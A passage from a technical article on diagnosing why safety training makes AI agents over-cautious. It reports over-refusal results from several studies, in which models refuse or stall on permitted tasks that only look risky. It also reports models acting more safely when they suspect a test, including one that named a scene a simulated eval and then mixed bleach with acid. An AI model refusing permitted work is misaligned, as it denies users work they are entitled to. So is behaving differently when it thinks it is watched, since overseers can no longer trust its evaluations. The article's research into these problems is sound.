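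Real agents won't produce such clean numbers. An agent trained at 1% may still delete some flagged only copies when training ends, as in the earlier example of a run stopped after 2,000 updates. That gap between the versions shrinks if training continues.

Sampling noise also limits what the test can show. With 200 cases per group, a rise in stopping from 10% to 20% is nearly three standard errors. But an agent that makes no mistakes on 200 dangerous cases could still have a true failure rate of 1.5%. Results also vary between training runs, so each share of dangerous cases in training needs several runs.

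A test also has to distinguish stopping out of caution from failing at the task. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested AI models on tasks in which a robot receives a harmless instruction in a hazardous scene, and paired each task with a control version without the hazard. When the models controlled a simulated robot arm, 37% of the control tasks they left incomplete had stopped after a failed robot action, such as a reach the arm couldn't make. Counting all of those as caution would have overstated how cautious the models were. Alt also recorded whether the model took a safe alternative when one was available, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

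### What each cause changes

The table lists the main causes, what should move as the share of danger rises, and a further run that can confirm each one.

| Cause | What moves | Confirming check |
|---|---|---|
| Slow learning | Clear cases of whichever kind is rare in training | Train longer at the same share, and the gap closes |
| Absorbed base rate | Only ambiguous cases | Show the agent the hidden fact, and the gap disappears |
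| Limited capacity | Clear cases as well as ambiguous ones | Use a larger network or train longer, and the gap shrinks |
| Shared features | Harmless look-alikes, more than unrelated harmless tasks | Add matched harmless examples, and the agent accepts the look-alikes but still stops at real danger |
| Changed hazard chances | Choices made before the hazard strikes | Restore the true rate or weight the outcomes |
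| Pooled harm budget | Clear cases, in step with the penalty multiplier | Fix the multiplier, and the gap disappears |
| Faulty reward | Harmless cases, even at an unchanged share | Score a fixed set of answers with the reward |

Between the 1% and 10% shares, the one-parameter network from the section on capacity switches from deleting every folder to leaving every folder alone. More training won't help that network, but it may help one that can represent the flag and hasn't yet learned to use it.

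In the two-parameter network from the section on shared features, caution spreads from dangerous cases to safe ones. After 2,000 updates, the network leaves alone 18% of folders that are the only copy when dangerous cases make up 1% of training, 94% at 10% and over 99% at 50%. At the same three shares, it also leaves alone 9%, 32% and 91% of redundant folders, which are safe to delete. A developer who tested only dangerous cases would see steady improvement and might raise the share of dangerous cases in training further.

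To test for the effect of hazard chances, the developer varies the failure rate instead of the starting mix. In the database example, this should change the agent's choice between the quick and the slow method, but usually not its repairs after a crash.

The multiplier λ in the training logs helps test whether the harm budget is changing the policy. In the earlier example with a reference policy, λ is 0 when risky jobs make up 1% or 10% of training and 13.3 when they make up half, and acceptance falls only in the third case. If λ stays constant while behavior in clear cases changes, the budget can't be the reason. This test works only with a reference penalty or something similar that makes the policy gradual. Without one, λ stays at 10 once the budget binds, even though acceptance of risky jobs keeps falling as their share rises.

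### Causes that are easy to confuse

Slow learning, limited capacity and shared features can all produce a gap on clear cases that shrinks with longer training. Trying a larger network doesn't show which cause is at work, because it may both represent more distinctions and share fewer parameters between two prompts. Training on matched harmless examples is more informative if the network and the number of updates stay fixed. These examples can teach the two-parameter network to use the flag sooner, but the one-parameter network has no way to use it.

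Matched examples can also appear to correct a base rate the agent has absorbed. Suppose training contains 100 folders called "thesis_final" that are the only copies of their contents, with no flag to mark them, and the agent leaves every folder of that name alone. If the developer adds more than 2,000 redundant folders with the same name, deletion becomes the best action and the excess caution disappears. But the agent now deletes the only copies too, because it can't tell them from the redundant ones. The developer therefore needs to test the dangerous counterpart of each harmless case. If stopping falls equally in both, the examples have changed the base rate. If it falls only in the harmless case, the agent has learned the distinction.

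Showing the agent the hidden fact can give a misleading result if the agent doesn't understand the form in which the fact appears. An agent trained with a flag may not understand a sentence in the user's message saying that a backup exists. Its stopping rate would then still depend on the training share, and an absorbed base rate would look like a problem of shared features. The fact should appear in a form the agent has already learned to use.

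An absorbed base rate and a changed hazard chance both make the agent rely on a wrong probability. A changed hazard chance concerns a failure that hasn't happened yet, so a developer can't reveal it to the agent. If the policy shift remains after the developer restores the true mix of starting situations, the changed hazard chance is the more likely cause.

Because several causes may operate in one agent, it helps to change one thing at a time and see how much of the gap remains, although the separate effects may not add up to the whole gap. For example, a larger network may learn a flag more quickly and so reduce the effect of the harm budget.

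### Experiments that varied the share of dangerous prompts

In the closest published reinforcement-learning experiment, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI trained chat models with a reward that was the sum of two scores (*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, 2024). An ordinary reward model scored helpfulness. For the second score, an AI grader judged whether simple statements about each answer were true, such as "it contains a short apology", and a small fitted formula combined those judgements.

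By human labels, the safety training used 2,679 prompts that the model should answer, 2,679 that it should flatly refuse and 513 about self-harm that called for a gentler refusal. Mu and colleagues then varied these amounts in a mid-sized model, one trained with about 0.5% of the compute of their largest. They report the following directions:

- Increasing the percentage of safety prompts made the model safer and slightly increased over-refusal. The style of its refusals improved most.
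- Changing the ratio of prompts to refuse to prompts to answer produced a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal.
- Raising the number of self-harm prompts from about a quarter of the number of prompts to answer to roughly the same number improved the style of the gentler refusals without harming other safety behaviour.

The second of these is the closest to oversampling dangerous situations, because the first changed the harmful and harmless safety prompts together. It shows that the mix of prompts can matter when the reward comes from rules applied to each answer, but it doesn't show why. The test set had 588 prompts the model should answer, 565 it should refuse and 185 it should refuse more gently. Every prompt had one correct kind of response, and there was no separate group of ambiguous prompts.

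A developer could use the prompts on which human and automatic labels disagree as the ambiguous group. Human labels agreed with the automatic ones on 85% of the prompts that the automatic system marked as ones to answer, and on 90% of those it marked for flat refusal. These disagreements may also cause over-refusal, since the rule-based reward followed the automatic labels and would sometimes have rewarded a refusal where a person wanted an answer.

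Mu and colleagues also ran into a faulty reward. Their first model trained on human safety ratings refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. The ratings for harmless prompts included too few refusals ranked as bad answers, so the data had three times as many examples of good refusals as bad ones. The reward model therefore scored a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. The safety data caused this even though it made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a refusal ranked as a bad answer to the ratings for each harmless prompt.

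Even after that correction, the reward made a large difference. Human judges found that the largest model trained on human ratings refused 15.3% of harmless prompts, while the largest trained with the rules refused 3.0%. Both used the same safety prompts in reinforcement learning, so the share of dangerous prompts can't explain the gap, though the models had also learned from different example answers beforehand. The judges rated 2.7% of the rule-trained model's answers unsafe and none of the other model's. In a separate comparison, replacing the AI grader with a larger one reduced over-refusal while safety stayed about the same.

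In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of safety data in supervised fine-tuning. They started with 20,000 general instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 harmful ones paired with safe responses, mostly refusals. Safety examples therefore made up between 0.5% and 9.1% of the training data. They trained three base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and found similar patterns in each.

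Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples, or 2.4% to 4.8% of the data, were enough to reduce harmful answers substantially. With 2,000, the main model was too cautious on more than half of 50 safe prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. It still answered ordinary instructions, and its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few safe prompts that sound dangerous.

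That pattern fits shared features as the cause, because behavior changed on the look-alikes but not on unrelated harmless tasks. It also agrees with the later work on refusal triggers. But adding safety examples to a fixed set of general ones raises both their number and their share, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. A run with 2,000 safety examples among 400,000 general ones, a 0.5% share, could help separate the two effects.

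Bianchi and colleagues also trained models on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, instead of harmful instructions, such as a request to write a guide to doing it. The models trained on questions complied more often with unsafe instructions. A test set that uses only the format of the training data would therefore overstate how well the model recognises danger.

Neither study tested prompts whose wording leaves it unclear whether the request is harmful. A person can clearly tell whether their look-alike prompts are harmful, even if a small model has trouble. So neither study shows how much of the extra caution came from a learned base rate.

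### Paired tests for agents that use tools

A paired test keeps a task's tools and steps the same while changing what makes it safe or dangerous. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses four versions of each task: ordinary permitted work, permitted work that looks risky, forbidden work that looks routine, and openly harmful work. The agent often has to use its tools before it finds out whether an action is permitted.

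The researchers ran 1,000 such families on 17 combinations of model and surrounding software. AI judges read every step and the final state of the simulated environment, and scored usefulness and safety separately. On a four-point scale, human scores were within one point of the AI judges' scores in 91% of usefulness comparisons and 97% of safety comparisons. The table gives five of the 17 results.

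| System | Risky-looking permitted tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in the OpenClaw agent software | 36.6% | 99.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The uncensored version of Qwen completes 90% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, so the ordinary version probably has the skill to do most of them and fails for another reason. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 are equally safe on the forbidden tasks, but Kimi K3 completes twice as many permitted ones, so blocking forbidden actions doesn't have to result in a low completion rate.

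The software around a model also affects how often it stops. The same model, GPT-5.5, completed 28.1% of the risky-looking permitted tasks inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 36.6% inside OpenClaw, which instructs the model to keep acting through its tools until it finishes. A developer comparing training mixes therefore needs to keep this software fixed.

Yang and colleagues tested finished models without varying their training data, so their results can't show whether oversampled danger caused the caution. But the four versions would be a good test set for agents trained on different shares of dangerous situations. If shared features are the cause, then as that share rises, agents should complete fewer of the permitted tasks that look risky but about as many of the ordinary ones. An absorbed base rate could produce the same pattern, because an agent that stops before looking up the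 permission doesn't yet know whether the task is allowed. Putting the permission in the first message would separate the two causes, because shared features might still make the agent cautious, but an absorbed base rate should not.

Yang and colleagues also trained a separate 14-billion-parameter model to rewrite the agent's reasoning just before each action. Completion of risky-looking permitted tasks rose in all ten systems they tried, by 18.2 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5's completion rate rose from 28.7% to 57.8%. It became no less safe on the forbidden tasks, though its safety over all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. Much of the original shortfall therefore didn't come from a lack of skill at the tasks. The gain doesn't show that GPT-5.5 had recognised the tasks as permitted, because some of the judgement came from the second model.

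In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) varied the training data. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to operate a computer from screenshots, and made dangerous versions of ordinary tasks by adding a hazard, such as a deceptive pop-up, a fake website or a malicious note in a file. Each dangerous version kept the original goal and always had a safe way to reach it. After every step, a detector checked whether the agent had triggered the hazard, so the agent couldn't hide the evidence later.

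The full training set had 2,199 ordinary demonstrations, 460 in which the agent avoided a hazard and finished the task, and 81 in which it refused a request that was harmful or couldn't be carried out safely. Kang and colleagues compared five mixtures, using the same number of supervised training steps for each. OSWorld measures success on ordinary computer tasks, and OS-BLIND measures how often the agent avoids a harmful outcome.

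| Training data | OSWorld success | OS-BLIND harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and avoided hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

The 81 refusals account for most of the rise in harm avoided, although they are only 3% of the full set. Replacing the avoided hazards with more refusals didn't increase harm avoided any further, and lowered success on ordinary tasks by 6.5 points.

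That loss could come from caution spreading to harmless work or from a lack of practice. Practice could matter because the demonstrations of avoided hazards also teach computer skills, and adding them to the ordinary tasks raised OSWorld success by 4.2 points. Counting refusals on OSWorld would help tell the two causes apart, since an over-cautious agent would decline tasks that a less skilled one would try and fail. OS-BLIND has a similar weakness because its score, as Kang and colleagues point out, treats a refusal, a safe completion and an accidental failure alike.

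They then continued reinforcement learning on 961 ordinary tasks and no dangerous ones. OSWorld success rose from 49.7% to 54.2%, and harm avoided fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. In this run, removing the dangerous tasks didn't make the agent forget much of what it had learned, though a longer run might.

Another experiment kept the share of dangerous situations fixed and changed what training rewarded. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) trained four models on pairs of better and worse attempts at tasks with simulated tools. In one task, which resembles the folder example, a user whose disk is almost full asks the agent to delete files. Plaut trained for safety, helpfulness, both in turn, or both at once.

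The results lay close to a line on which more safety meant less helpfulness (R² = 0.77, where 1 is a perfect fit). Training on both at once gave another point on that line, even though the training data included attempts that scored well on both, for example by gathering information and then offering the user clear options. About 84% of the gain from safety training remained after subsequent training on helpfulness.

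A developer who ran the three-share test but reported only average safety and average helpfulness could get a similar line from almost any cause in the signature table. Telling the causes apart requires separate averages for clear and ambiguous cases. Plaut's scoring method is still worth copying. It used one AI evaluator's preferences for training and a different evaluator to score the result, which reduces the chance that an agent scores well by learning one evaluator's quirks.

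### When the agent suspects a test

An agent may behave more safely because it thinks someone is testing it. Alt looked for signs of this in the models' visible reasoning across SayDo's 11 tasks, which run in six settings, from a chat question about a robot to control of a simulated arm. Models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of dangerous episodes where they gave a single answer and 6% of those where they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

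This correlation has other possible explanations. Blatant hazards may make a model both more suspicious and more careful. Suspicion was also more common in single answers than in step-by-step control, and the six models together acted unsafely 21% of the time in single answers and 43% of the time in step-by-step control. Pooling the settings could therefore produce a gap even if suspicion had no effect. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash described the scene as "a simulated eval" and then mixed bleach with acid anyway. The measure also depends on how much reasoning a model reveals, and the GPT models revealed very little.

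Suspicion could still distort a comparison between training mixes. If a script gives artificial-looking names to the only copies in the extra training cases, the agent can learn to rely on those names, as with the shared date format in the earlier example. If the same script builds the test set, the agent trained at 50% may do very well on the dangerous test cases by stopping whenever a folder looks artificial, yet might still delete an only copy on a real server. If the script also made the clearly safe cases, the agent would stop on those too and look over-cautious because of the names, not because of how common danger is.

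Rewriting the same cases with details from real servers would expose this, because the stopping rate would change while the facts stayed the same. Early versions of Alt's scenarios that opened with the hazard often made models suspect a test, so Alt put one or two routine jobs before each hazard, which reduced suspicion. For the folder agent, these could be a few ordinary clean-up requests. They must not contain information about how common only copies are, or they will also change the agent's estimate of the base rate.
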